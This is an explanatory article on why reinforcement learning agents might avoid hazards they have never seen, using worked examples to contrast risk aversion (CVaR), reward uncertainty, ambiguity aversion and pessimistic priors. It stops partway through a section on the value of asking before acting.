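# Risk aversion or reward uncertainty: why reinforcement learning agents avoid hazards they have never seen

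## The question and the two explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. A trained agent often encounters things that were not in its training, and some of them are harmful. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual illustration. An engineer builds a robot that has to reach a target across open ground. She expects the ground to be grass lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass, and she tests it only on maps of grass and dirt. When the robot is put to use, there is lava between it and the target.

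In the original story, the robot drives into the lava and is destroyed. Suppose it goes around the lava instead, even though nobody told it that lava is bad and it has never touched any. One explanation is that the robot is unsure what reward lava gives. Another is that it is averse to risk. An agent can have either property without the other, although people tend not to separate them in everyday speech because a careful person is usually both unsure and averse to danger.

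### States, rewards and returns

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the square of the map on which the robot stands. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving one square north. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each action in each state. For example, it might assign minus one to a square of grass. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, sometimes at random. The *transition probabilities* specify how likely each next state is after each action. On wet ground, for example, a step north might succeed nine times in ten.

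The *return* is the sum of all rewards along a run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that lies three steps ahead adds 7.29 to the return. The environment is random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the same policy yields different returns on different runs. The *expected return* is the probability-weighted average of these returns, and standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes it. An agent that does this is risk-neutral, meaning that the spread of outcomes doesn't affect its choices. Petrik (2023), in the summer-school talk *Safe RL*, gives the example of a farm with three policies for controlling pests. Each has an expected profit of $1,000 for the season, but the distributions of profit are very different, and some include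 heavy losses. A risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer any of the three.

### Belief and two kinds of uncertainty

So far the reward function has been a single fixed rule. An agent may instead have reward uncertainty, meaning that it holds a probability distribution over several possible reward functions. The distribution before the evidence is the *prior*, and the distribution after it is the *posterior*. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether grass is costly or free. It sees a person walk around a lawn, which is four times as likely if grass is costly as if it is free. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that grass is costly by four, so the posterior probability that grass is costly is 80%.

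The same observation does not change the robot's belief about lava. There was no lava near the lawn, so the person would have walked the same way whether lava was deadly or harmless, and the robot multiplies its odds by one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this reasoning to the reward function that the engineer wrote. On maps without lava, a function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it produce identical behaviour. The engineer's choice of the second is therefore no evidence that she wanted the robot to ignore lava, and a robot that treats the written function as a clue to her intention should give both versions similar weight.

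This kind of uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and more data can remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself and remains however much the agent learns. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word. Both kinds can also apply to one object. Someone holding an unfamiliar coin does not know whether it is biased or how the next flip will land. After a thousand flips, they would know about the bias but still not how the next flip will land.

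The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model used. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss becomes partly predictable to somebody who knows the coin's full physical state, so some of what looked like chance was missing knowledge. A workable division for the robot is that once it knows how often a burning patch flares up, its uncertainty about whether the patch will do so as it passes is aleatoric, while its uncertainty about what the patch is worth to the engineer is epistemic.

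### What each explanation claims

Under reward uncertainty, the robot does not know how much reward lava gives. Its posterior might assign equal probability to two reward functions, one in which a square of lava earns +2 and one in which it earns −10. The robot is nearly certain of the values of grass and dirt, so it is nearly certain of the return from a route over them, but the return from a route over lava depends heavily on which function is right. This uncertainty alone does not change any single choice of a risk-neutral robot, so something else must cause the detour. In this example, lava's average value of −4 is low enough to make a risk-neutral robot go around it if the detour is short.

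Under risk aversion, the robot may know exactly the reward for entering lava and the probability of each outcome. It goes round the lava because its objective replaces the expected return $\mathbb{E}[G]$ with another summary, $\rho(G)$, that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. The term "risk-averse" describes this objective and does not imply that the agent feels fear.

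A third possibility is that the agent avoids the hazard by accident. Most modern agents are neural networks, which produce an output for every input, even one unlike anything in their training. In the original story, a terrain classifier returns a meaningless label for lava, which therefore gets what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an arbitrary reward. They present this as a path to disaster, but an arbitrary reward can also be low. If lava resembles grass in the features the network uses, the robot will go round it for the same reason it goes round lawns. The robot would look cautious, even though it had no distribution over reward functions and gave no special weight to bad outcomes.

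### Risk aversion in numbers

Many researchers make risk aversion precise with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases. In reinforcement learning the cases are whole runs, or trajectories, and *Return Capping* (2025) defines CVaR at level $\alpha$ as the expected return of the worst-performing share $\alpha$ of them. With $N$ equally likely outcomes and $\alpha = k/N$, CVaR is the average of the $k$ worst.

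Take a robot that has to choose between a shortcut over a cooled lava crust, which it has studied thoroughly, and a detour on dirt. The detour always returns 6. The shortcut has ten equally likely returns:

12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 2, −20

Their mean is 7.8, so a risk-neutral robot takes the shortcut. The CVaR at 20% is the average of the two worst returns, 2 and −20, which is −9. A robot that maximizes CVaR at 20% therefore takes the detour, which returns 6, giving up 1.8 in expected return. The level $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse the robot is. At 70%, the seven worst returns average exactly 6, so the robot is indifferent. At any lower level, it takes the detour.

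When $\alpha$ falls between outcomes, the calculation needs some care. At 15%, the worst outcome counts in full and the second worst counts for half, which gives −12.7. People often define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the cut-off, and that would give −9 here. Petrik warns that this version is wrong for discrete outcomes and uses a formula that splits the borderline case correctly:

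$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{z}\left( z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - G,\, 0)\big]\right)$$

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) gives an equivalent description of the extra weight on bad outcomes. The paper works with costs, but the same idea applies to rewards. CVaR is the ordinary expectation after shifting probability towards the worst outcomes, where no outcome's probability may grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 20\%$ the factor is five. The probabilities of the returns 2 and −20 rise from 10% to 50% each, those of the other eight fall to zero, and the new average is −9, as before. At $\alpha = 1$ nothing shifts and CVaR equals the mean. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome.

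### Known odds and unknown odds

In the crust example, the robot had all ten returns and their probabilities. It has neither for lava, which it has never encountered, and an aversion to lacking that information is a separate trait from risk aversion. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) made this distinction using hypothetical bets on balls drawn from urns.

One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn has the right colour and nothing otherwise. Most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is consistent with both preferences. If $p$ is the probability such a person assigns to red in that urn, the choice about red implies $p < 1/2$, but the choice about black implies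 $1 - p < 1/2$, and so $p > 1/2$.

This pattern shows *ambiguity aversion*, which means giving up some expected reward to avoid options whose probabilities or rewards are themselves uncertain. Risk aversion does not explain it, because every bet has the same two prizes, $100 and nothing, and a person who cares only about prizes and their probabilities would still need one value of $p$ that explains both choices. Somebody who prefers $45 for certain to a bet on the 50–50 urn is risk-averse, whereas somebody who thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown urn, but would still pay $5 to move the bet to the known one, is ambiguity-averse. Ellsberg observed that many people in such situations act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates, though they do not expect the worst. A simple rule with this effect is to judge each bet by the least favourable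 mix that one takes seriously. If the unknown urn might hold anything from 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on either colour is worth $40 at worst, against $50 for the known urn.

Worst-case planning applies the same rule to reward functions: the agent chooses the plan whose lowest value across the functions it considers is highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their robot's planning "risk-averse", but the spread that it guards against lies in the reward function and not in any known chance of harm, which makes it a case of ambiguity aversion. The formal difference is a matter of where the pessimism enters. Writing $R$ for the unknown reward function, an ambiguity-averse agent maximizes

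$$\rho_R\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid R]\big)$$

An agent averse to reward uncertainty averages over chance for each candidate $R$, as a risk-neutral agent would, and applies the pessimistic summary $\rho$ only across the resulting averages. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) builds its "ambiguity-averse" decision problems this way, but with uncertain transition probabilities instead of uncertain rewards. A designer can also apply $\rho$ to the variation from chance and the variation across candidates at once, which makes the agent averse to both risk and reward uncertainty.

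The two traits can be hard to tell apart by an agent's behavior. Chow and colleagues proved that the CVaR of an agent's total cost equals its expected cost under the worst errors in its transition probabilities, provided the errors stay within a fixed overall limit. An agent that dislikes known risks and an agent that distrusts its own model to a matching degree will then choose the same policy, and watching them on that one task could not show which is which.

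### Three meanings of "unseen"

Claims that an agent avoids hazards it has never seen can refer to three quite different situations.

If a robot encountered lava in training and a new map only rearranges the walls, paths and lava, the robot has to recognize the lava and plan around it. A risk-neutral agent with one fixed, correct reward function can do that, so avoiding the lava in this case is not evidence of either risk aversion or reward uncertainty.

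*A known hazard in a new place.* In training, the robot encountered lava only along the outer walls, but now lava lies across the middle of the room. A reward function that penalizes lava and one that penalizes squares near the wall fit the training data equally well. An agent that learned to keep away from walls will walk straight through the lava. Reward uncertainty can help explain caution here, since an agent that keeps both functions in its posterior has a reason to hesitate.

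The hazard may also be of a wholly new kind, as when there was no lava in training. The training data then contain no information about lava's value, so the agent's behavior must come from its prior, its attitude to uncertainty or how its learned behavior happens to extrapolate. The engineer's robot is in this situation, where the two explanations compete most directly. Success in a new layout is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a new kind of hazard.

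### Why the answer matters

A designer who wants the robot to be more cautious needs to know what made it cautious. If the cause was reward uncertainty, the designer has to make sure that the robot's beliefs about the reward stay uncertain where there is little evidence and give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes such an approximation. Their example is a robot that perceives terrain only as red, green and blue values and considers only reward functions that are linear in those values. Probably no such function captures what the engineer wants, and if so, the robot cannot infer one that does.

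If the avoidance came from risk aversion, the objective is the part to work on, and the typical failure is different. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates the chance of a crash from the crashes in its data and then minimizes CVaR. While the data contain no crash, the estimate is zero, the distribution has no bad tail, and the agent drives into the hazard however small its $\alpha$. CVaR gives bad outcomes more weight, but an outcome with an estimated probability of zero still has a probability of zero after reweighting. A risk-averse agent that is wrongly certain is therefore least protected against the hazards it has observed least.

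Caution about unknown odds fails in the opposite case, when the odds are known. An agent that guards only against its own ignorance, and otherwise goes by expected reward, will accept a severe danger once it knows the probabilities well and the average looks favourable, so it would take the shortcut over the crust. Löhr and colleagues conclude that neither protection "suffices alone". Ambiguity aversion can also make an agent miss something good. A robot that plans for the worst reward function avoids lava but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it also avoids an unexpected pot of gold. More evidence can correct this, for instance if the engineer tells the robot what the new thing is worth. It would not change how a risk-averse robot treats the crust, because that robot already knows the odds.

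If the robot avoids lava only by an accident of how its network extrapolates, the designer has nothing to adjust. Retraining the network from a different random starting point, or changing the lava's colour slightly, could make the robot drive straight across.

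## Why reward uncertainty alone does not change a single choice

A robot is four steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. The short route crosses one tile of a type the robot has never encountered, and a detour around the tile takes eight steps. The robot assigns equal probability to the tile's reward being +10 or −10. It cannot test the tile or ask anyone about it, and future rewards are not discounted.

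The detour returns 10 − 8 = 2 whatever the tile is worth. The short route returns 16 if the tile is good and −4 if it is bad, which averages 6, so a risk-neutral robot walks over the tile. It would do the same if it were certain that the tile was worth nothing, because the short route would then return 6. Even if the tile were worth +1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability, the short route would still average 6 and the robot would still cross.

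### Averaging over reward functions

The same thing happens with any distribution over reward functions. The proof is easiest when the reward is linear in *features*, which are numbers that describe what happens along a route. Three features are enough for the tile problem: whether the robot reaches the goal, how many steps it takes, and how many unknown tiles it crosses. The short route has the features (1, 4, 1) and the detour has (1, 8, 0). A reward function is then a list of weights $w$, here 10 for the goal, −1 for a step and an uncertain number for the tile. Writing $\phi(\pi)$ for the expected features of a plan $\pi$, the plan's expected value under the posterior is

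$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w^\top \phi(\pi)\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_w[w]\big)^\top \phi(\pi)$$

The features depend on where the robot walks, not on which weights are right, so they can be moved outside the average. The right-hand side is the plan's value for a robot certain that the weights equal their posterior mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in the appendix to their paper on the lava robot. For this reason, their robot does not simply maximize expected reward, which would discard the uncertainty that their method is designed to obtain.

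Linear features make the algebra short, but the result does not depend on them. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove it for an arbitrary distribution over reward functions, adapting a 2007 proof by Ramachandran and Amir for problems small enough to write out as a table. Let $\tau$ be a run of the policy, passing through states $s_0, s_1, \dots$, and let $\bar R(s)$ be the average reward of state $s$ over the candidate functions. Then

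$$\mathbb{E}_R\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_R[R(s_t)]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t)\Big]$$

On the left, the agent averages over runs for each candidate $R$ and then averages over the candidates. The first equality swaps the order of these averages, just as the mean of a table of numbers is the same whether one adds up rows or columns first, and then moves the average over candidates inside the sum. Both steps are valid as long as the returns are bounded. $R$ can take any form, including the output of a large neural network, because a return is a sum of rewards and is therefore linear in the reward function itself.

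One has to average the rewards, though, not the parameters that produce them. Suppose a model computes the tile's reward as $\theta^2$, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be 3 or −3. The average parameter is 0, which would give a reward of 0, but the average reward is 9.

The result also means that a common way of training reward models loses no information that a risk-neutral planner could use. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict rewards from examples of behavior, penalizing its squared error. They prove that its output converges to the posterior mean, given enough data and a network flexible enough to represent it. A planner that maximizes this single number per state therefore does as well on average as one that uses the whole posterior. Similarly, if a planner uses only the average output of an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data, the networks'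 disagreement does not affect its choices.

Switching from reward to regret does not change this. Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the true reward function. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the policy with the lowest average regret is again the best policy for the posterior mean. If the robot crosses and the tile is bad, it loses 6 compared with the detour, so its average regret is 3. If it takes the detour and the tile is good, it loses 14 compared with crossing, so its average regret is 7. The difference between the two routes is still 4.

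The proof relies on the runs being the same for every candidate reward function. That holds when the agent has to fix its behavior without further evidence about the reward. If it can learn more about the reward as it acts and adjust its behavior, its runs depend on which reward function is true, and it can gain from knowing how uncertain it is.

A risk-neutral agent that knows the transition probabilities can average over uncertain rewards once and then solve an ordinary planning problem. Averaging in this way can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins in a start state. After each step it stays there with an unknown probability $X$, and otherwise it moves permanently to a state that gives no reward. For a given $X$ the expected return is $1/(1-\gamma X)$. If $X$ is uniformly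 distributed between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the average of this return is 2.56, but inserting the average $X$ of 0.5 gives only 1.82. The two differ because the same $X$ governs every step, so the return depends on $X^2$, $X^3$ and so on, and the mean of $X$ does not determine the means of its powers. The agent therefore has to keep the whole distribution, and finding its best policy is in general computationally intractable (NP-hard).

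### Four agents at the tile

To make the robot take the detour, a designer can change either its objective or its belief about the tile.

| Agent | Belief about the tile | Value of short route | Value of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | +10 or −10, equal odds | 6 | 2 | crosses |
| Worst-case planner | +10 or −10, equal odds | −4 | 2 | detours |
| CVaR maximizer | certainly 0 | 6 | 2 | crosses |
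| Risk-neutral | −10 with probability 80%, otherwise +10 | 0 | 2 | detours |

The worst-case planner has the same belief as the risk-neutral agent that crosses, so it takes the detour only because of its objective. The CVaR maximizer believes the short route has only one possible return, so it has no tail of bad returns to avoid, just like the agent whose data contained no crash.

The agent that thinks −10 has a probability of 80% takes the detour without any risk aversion. It expects the tile to be worth −6 on average and would make the same choice if it were certain of −6. It therefore avoids the tile because the average is low, not because the reward is uncertain. Its preference switches at 70%, where the tile averages −4 and the two routes are equally good. If the agent starts out with a similarly negative belief about everything unfamiliar, it has a pessimistic prior.

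### Objectives that penalize spread

An agent whose uncertainty itself is to affect its choice needs an objective that does something other than average over the candidate reward functions. Worst-case planning is the bluntest of these:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}[G \mid R, \pi]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidates, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtain by sampling from the posterior. Once a candidate is in the set, its probability is irrelevant. A robot that gives −10 only a 1% chance will still take the detour if that candidate is among its samples.

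The designer also has to decide whether the minimum applies to a whole route or to each step. With $\xi$ for a route and $\phi(s_t)$ for the features at step $t$, the two versions are

$$\max_\xi \min_{w} \, w^\top \phi(\xi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_t \min_{w} \, w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

Suppose a four-step route crosses one red tile and one blue tile, and the rest of the route is worth 6. The robot has two candidate reward functions, one in which red is worth +10 and blue −10, and one in which these values are swapped. If it takes the minimum over the candidates for the whole route, the route is worth 6, because the two tiles cancel out under either candidate. If it takes the minimum at each step, both tiles count as −10 and the route is worth −14, although neither candidate gives it that value. The step-by-step calculation is more conservative because the minimum can come from a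 different reward function at each step.

A less extreme objective applies CVaR to the expected returns under the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{R}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid R, \pi]\big)$$

With even odds on the tile, the short route scores −4 for any $\alpha$ up to 50% and then rises, reaching the ordinary average of 6 at 100%. The agent takes the detour as long as $\alpha$ is below about 71%. This agent differs from the CVaR maximizer in the table only in its beliefs. Both would avoid a spread of returns, but only the agent with even odds on +10 and −10 believes the short route has one.

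A third option is to subtract a multiple of the variance:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid R,\pi]\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_R\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid R,\pi]\big)$$

The short route has a variance of 100, so the agent takes the detour when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.04. Variance is easy to compute, but it counts returns above the mean as well as those below it. Suppose the tile were worth either 0 or +30 with equal probability. The short route would then return 6 or 36, at least 4 more than the detour in either case. But its mean would be 21 and its variance 225, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ it would score −1.5 and the agent would take the detour. The worst-case and CVaR objectives prevent this mistake, because an option that is better under every candidate never scores lower on them.

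They have a different weakness, in that they depend on where each reward function has its zero. Suppose the candidate in which the tile is bad also gives the robot 20 points for being switched on, which adds 20 to both routes. The short route now returns 16 under either candidate, while the detour returns 22 under this candidate and 2 under the other. A worst-case planner compares 16 with 2 and crosses the tile, although the bonus hasn't changed how either candidate ranks the routes. The risk-neutral agent's choice stays the same, because the bonus raises the average return of each route by 10.

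Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's rewards against a reference. If the reference is the detour, the short route is worth +14 or −6 relative to it, and the planner takes the detour. If the reference is the short route, the detour is worth −14 or +6, and the planner takes the short route. The planner chooses the reference unless another option is better under every candidate. They suggest using the starting state as the reference, which makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is, or using the behavior the robot would have shown in training. Either choice gives the planner a default, and much of a worst-case planner's caution consists of returning to that default.

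A related problem is that risk-neutral planning depends on how each candidate reward function is scaled. Tripling all rewards in the candidate where the tile is bad doesn't change that candidate's ranking of the routes, but the short route then averages 2 and the detour 4, so the risk-neutral robot switches to the detour. A posterior over reward functions therefore determines a choice only if the candidates share a common unit.

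Penalizing spread also makes planning harder. The standard methods are forms of *dynamic programming*, which finds the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Benyamine and colleagues found that when the transition probabilities are uncertain, only the mean, the worst case and the best case still allow this, among objectives that depend only on the distribution of a plan's value and meet mild regularity conditions. Planning for CVaR over the posterior requires a change, such as storing extra information in the state or applying the risk measure anew at each step. Their framework assumes the rewards are known, but worst-case planning over uncertain rewards has a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that when the minimum applies to a whole route, the score may no longer split into a reward for each state.

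### One curve for risk, another for ambiguity

Economists have a model that keeps aversion to known chances and aversion to unknown ones apart. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, designed it for a person who is unsure which probabilities are right. If each candidate reward function takes the place of a candidate set of probabilities, the value of a plan is

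$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}[u(G) \mid R, \pi]\big)\Big]$$

For each candidate $R$, the agent passes every possible return through the curve $u$ and averages over chance. It then passes the result through $\varphi$ and averages over the candidates. A curve that flattens as it rises gives losses more weight than equal gains, so a $u$ of this shape produces risk aversion and a $\varphi$ of this shape produces ambiguity aversion. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the two averages merge into one and the agent treats both kinds of uncertainty alike. If $u$ is straight as well, the agent is risk-neutral and again needs only the posterior mean.

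If $u$ is straight and $\varphi(x) = -e^{-ax}/a$, which in this model gives constant ambiguity aversion, we can calculate the certain return that the robot would value as highly as the short route. At $a = 0.05$ this return is 3.6, which is more than the detour's 2, so the robot crosses. At $a = 0.1$ it is 1.7, so the robot takes the detour. At $a = 1$ it is −3.3, and it approaches the worst case of −4 as $a$ grows, so worst-case planning is the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion.

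Suppose we replace the unknown tile with one that the robot knows gives +10 or −10 on a fair coin flip each time someone steps on it. Only one reward rule is now possible, so $\varphi$ has nothing to average over. The robot with $a = 0.1$ and a straight $u$ values this route at 6 and crosses, though it went around the unknown tile. A robot with the same curve as its $u$ and a straight $\varphi$ values both routes at 1.7 and avoids both tiles. Its avoidance of the unknown tile shows that ordinary risk aversion is enough to make reward uncertainty matter. The equivalence with the posterior mean fails for this robot because $u(G)$, unlike $G$, isn't linear in the reward function.

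Worst-case planning does not separate an agent's beliefs from its attitude toward uncertainty. In a working-paper version of their paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) point out that a larger set of candidates could mean either that the agent has less information or that it is more averse to lacking information, and the formula is the same in both cases. In the smooth model, the distribution over candidates represents the agent's beliefs and $\varphi$ represents its attitude toward uncertainty, so a researcher can hold one fixed and vary the other.

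The working paper also gives a reason someone might have two curves. A manager asks several experts for the probability that a venture will succeed, and they disagree. The manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but trusts this number much less than a 20% chance in a lottery and wants to be more careful with it. The original derivation assumed that one could observe how people bet on which probabilities are right. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) instead derived the formula from preferences over ordinary bets, whose prizes may be lotteries with known odds.

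### Pessimism that fades with data

If an agent is cautious because it lacks knowledge, it should become less cautious as it learns. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how quickly this happens in a *Bayesian risk MDP*. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The agent has a posterior over the model's unknown parameters $\theta$, and for a given policy it defines the value of each state by

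$$V(s) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\theta}\big(r_\theta(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\theta[V(s')]\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the usual calculation for one possible model, the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. CVaR then averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of models. The agent repeats this at every step as though it drew a new model from the posterior each time, which makes dynamic programming possible again.

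Wang and Zhou proved that values computed in this way are on average too low, and they derived the size of the gap. In the simple case where all states are equally uncertain, their result reduces to

$$V_{\text{true}} - V_{\text{estimated}} \approx \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\sigma\, k(\alpha)}{\sqrt{N}}$$

plus an estimation error that averages to zero. $N$ is the number of observed transitions. The factor $k(\alpha)$ measures the aversion: it is 0 when the agent averages over all models, 1.40 for the worst 20% and 2.06 for the worst 5%. The term $\sigma$ is larger when the possible next states differ more in value, and when fewer of the observations come from the state in question. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\sigma = 10$ and $\alpha = 20\%$, the agent underestimates its policy by 12.6 after 100 observations and by 1.26 after 10,000. The first fraction equals 9 in this example because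 the agent is pessimistic again at every future step.

So the designer sets $\alpha$ once, and the agent becomes less cautious as it gathers data, which would not happen if it were averse to a known risk. The theorem assumes known rewards and uncertain transitions, so it does not directly cover the unknown tile. Something similar holds for a reward that the agent can sample repeatedly, because the width of the posterior on its mean also shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

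For an unseen hazard, however, another assumption matters more, which is that each state's share of the data does not vanish as $N$ grows. A robot trained on grass and dirt gathers no data about lava, however long it trains. It becomes less pessimistic about grass and dirt but stays as pessimistic about lava as its prior made it. Penalizing epistemic uncertainty appeals to designers because the penalty is concentrated on things the robot does not know, but this also means the prior determines how large the penalty is.

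### Whether a consistent agent has reason to care

Critics of ambiguity aversion consider it a mistake, however natural it feels, because it violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. An agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies the principle automatically.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that people who give up the principle commit themselves to choices that most economists would call absurd. Their draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), contains worked examples using an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Consider somebody who judges every bet by the mix of red and yellow least favourable to it. One ticket pays $10 if the ball is black or yellow. A second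 ticket costs slightly more, say ten cents more. It pays $10 if the ball is yellow, and if it is not, the holder is told so and may then bet on black or red.

The buyer takes the second ticket and plans to bet on red. That plan wins on red or yellow, which together make up 80 of the 120 balls whatever the mix, so it is worth $6.67 before the fee. The plain ticket is worth only $3.33 in the worst case. Then the buyer learns that the ball is not yellow. There might be no red balls, so a bet on red is now worth nothing in the worst case. A bet on black has at least a one in three chance of winning, so it is worth at least $3.33. The buyer switches to black and ends up with a ticket that wins on black or yellow, just as the plain ticket does, but costs ten cents more.

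A buyer who foresees the switch can avoid it by refusing to hear whether the ball is yellow, and might even pay not to be told. The buyer could also stick to the original plan regardless, but in a variant of the example this makes the choice between black and red depend on whether the buyer paid $3 earlier, which neither choice can recover. A robot that plans for the worst case and replans by the same rule after each observation has the same problem. The problem does not arise at the tile, because the robot chooses once and learns nothing before it acts. A worst-case planner still gives up 4 in expected reward there.

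Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the urn preferences as a useful habit applied in the wrong place. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows more about it or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to be wary. The blog essay *Knightian uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion by constructing an agent that maximizes expected utility and still behaves like a worst-case planner. The agent has to believe that nature resolves every ambiguity to its disadvantage, and the essay rejects the worst-case rule because that belief is unreasonable. Applied to the tile, the argument is that no one sets the tile's reward in response to the robot's choice.

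Defenders of the distinction question where the probabilities come from. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that without information any choice of prior is arbitrary, and that it can be more rational to admit this than to act on a made-up number. In the tile example, a risk-neutral robot crosses if it gives −10 a probability of 69% and detours at 71%, but if nothing in its training bears on the tile, it has no basis there for preferring either figure.

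Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing models fail to make the urn preferences rational, but thinks that an agent with vague beliefs can reasonably look for robust choices, meaning ones that hold up across the beliefs it might have. What counts as robust depends on the context, and Nehring accepts that such an agent will legitimately violate some of the usual consistency conditions.

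The critics' case is strongest for agents that act over time and receive information, which includes almost any robot in use. The defenders are right that a single prior can settle a choice without evidence, but a worst-case planner needs a set of candidates and a reference point, which can be just as arbitrary. None of this affects the equivalence with the posterior mean, which is arithmetic. A risk-neutral Bayesian that must choose once, with no chance to learn more, will avoid the tile only if it expects the tile to be bad enough on average.

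## How an agent without risk aversion can still be cautious

A robot that maximizes expected reward can still avoid an unfamiliar kind of tile. It may start out expecting unfamiliar things to be bad, it may be able to find out about the tile before stepping on it, or a mistake may lose it all the reward it would have earned afterwards. In each case it weights every outcome by its probability and gives bad outcomes no extra weight. A robot that will pass the same tile many times has less reason to avoid it, because it can gain by trying it once.

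### Expecting the unfamiliar to be bad

In the tile problem, the short route returns 6 if the tile is harmless, and the detour returns 2. Suppose the robot believes that the tile carries a penalty of $X$ with probability $p$ and is otherwise harmless. The short route's expected return is then $6 - pX$, so the robot takes the detour whenever $pX$ is more than 4. If the penalty is 10, the robot takes the detour only when it thinks the tile is more than 40% likely to be harmful. If the penalty is 1,000, any probability above 0.4% is enough, so a robot that is 99% sure the tile is harmless will still take the detour.

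The same robot would still cross the coin-flip tile from the previous section, whose odds it knows. Its caution here is therefore not risk aversion, though an observer could easily mistake it for that.

A robot can get a pessimistic prior from its designer or from past experience in which new kinds of ground were usually harmful. (Researchers have fitted similar expectations of danger to the behavior of mice, as a later section describes.) A robot that is too optimistic about the tile steps on it and, if it survives, learns that it is harmful, but one that is too pessimistic can go on avoiding a harmless tile indefinitely.

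### Asking before acting

Suppose again that the tile is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, but that the robot can first ask the engineer, who answers truthfully. Asking reduces its reward by 1. If the tile is good, the robot crosses and gets 15. If it is bad, the robot takes the detour and gets 1. The average is 8 with asking and 6 for crossing without asking, so the risk-neutral robot asks.

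Replacing the uncertain reward with its average no longer gives the right behavior, because the robot's route now depends on the answer it receives. A robot certain that the tile is worth 0 would give up no reward for an answer, but this uncertain robot would give up as much as 3. If the tile were worth +1,000 or −1,000, it would give up as much as 498. Information has value only if it could change the robot's choice. If the tile were worth +2 or −2, the short route would beat the detour either way, so the answer would be worthless. With a bad tile at −10, a good one at +10 and a reward penalty of 1 for asking, asking is the best option as long as the probability of a bad tile is between about 17% and 93%.

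The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets it out as follows. The agent will learn which of several events $E$ is true and then choose among options $f$, and

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

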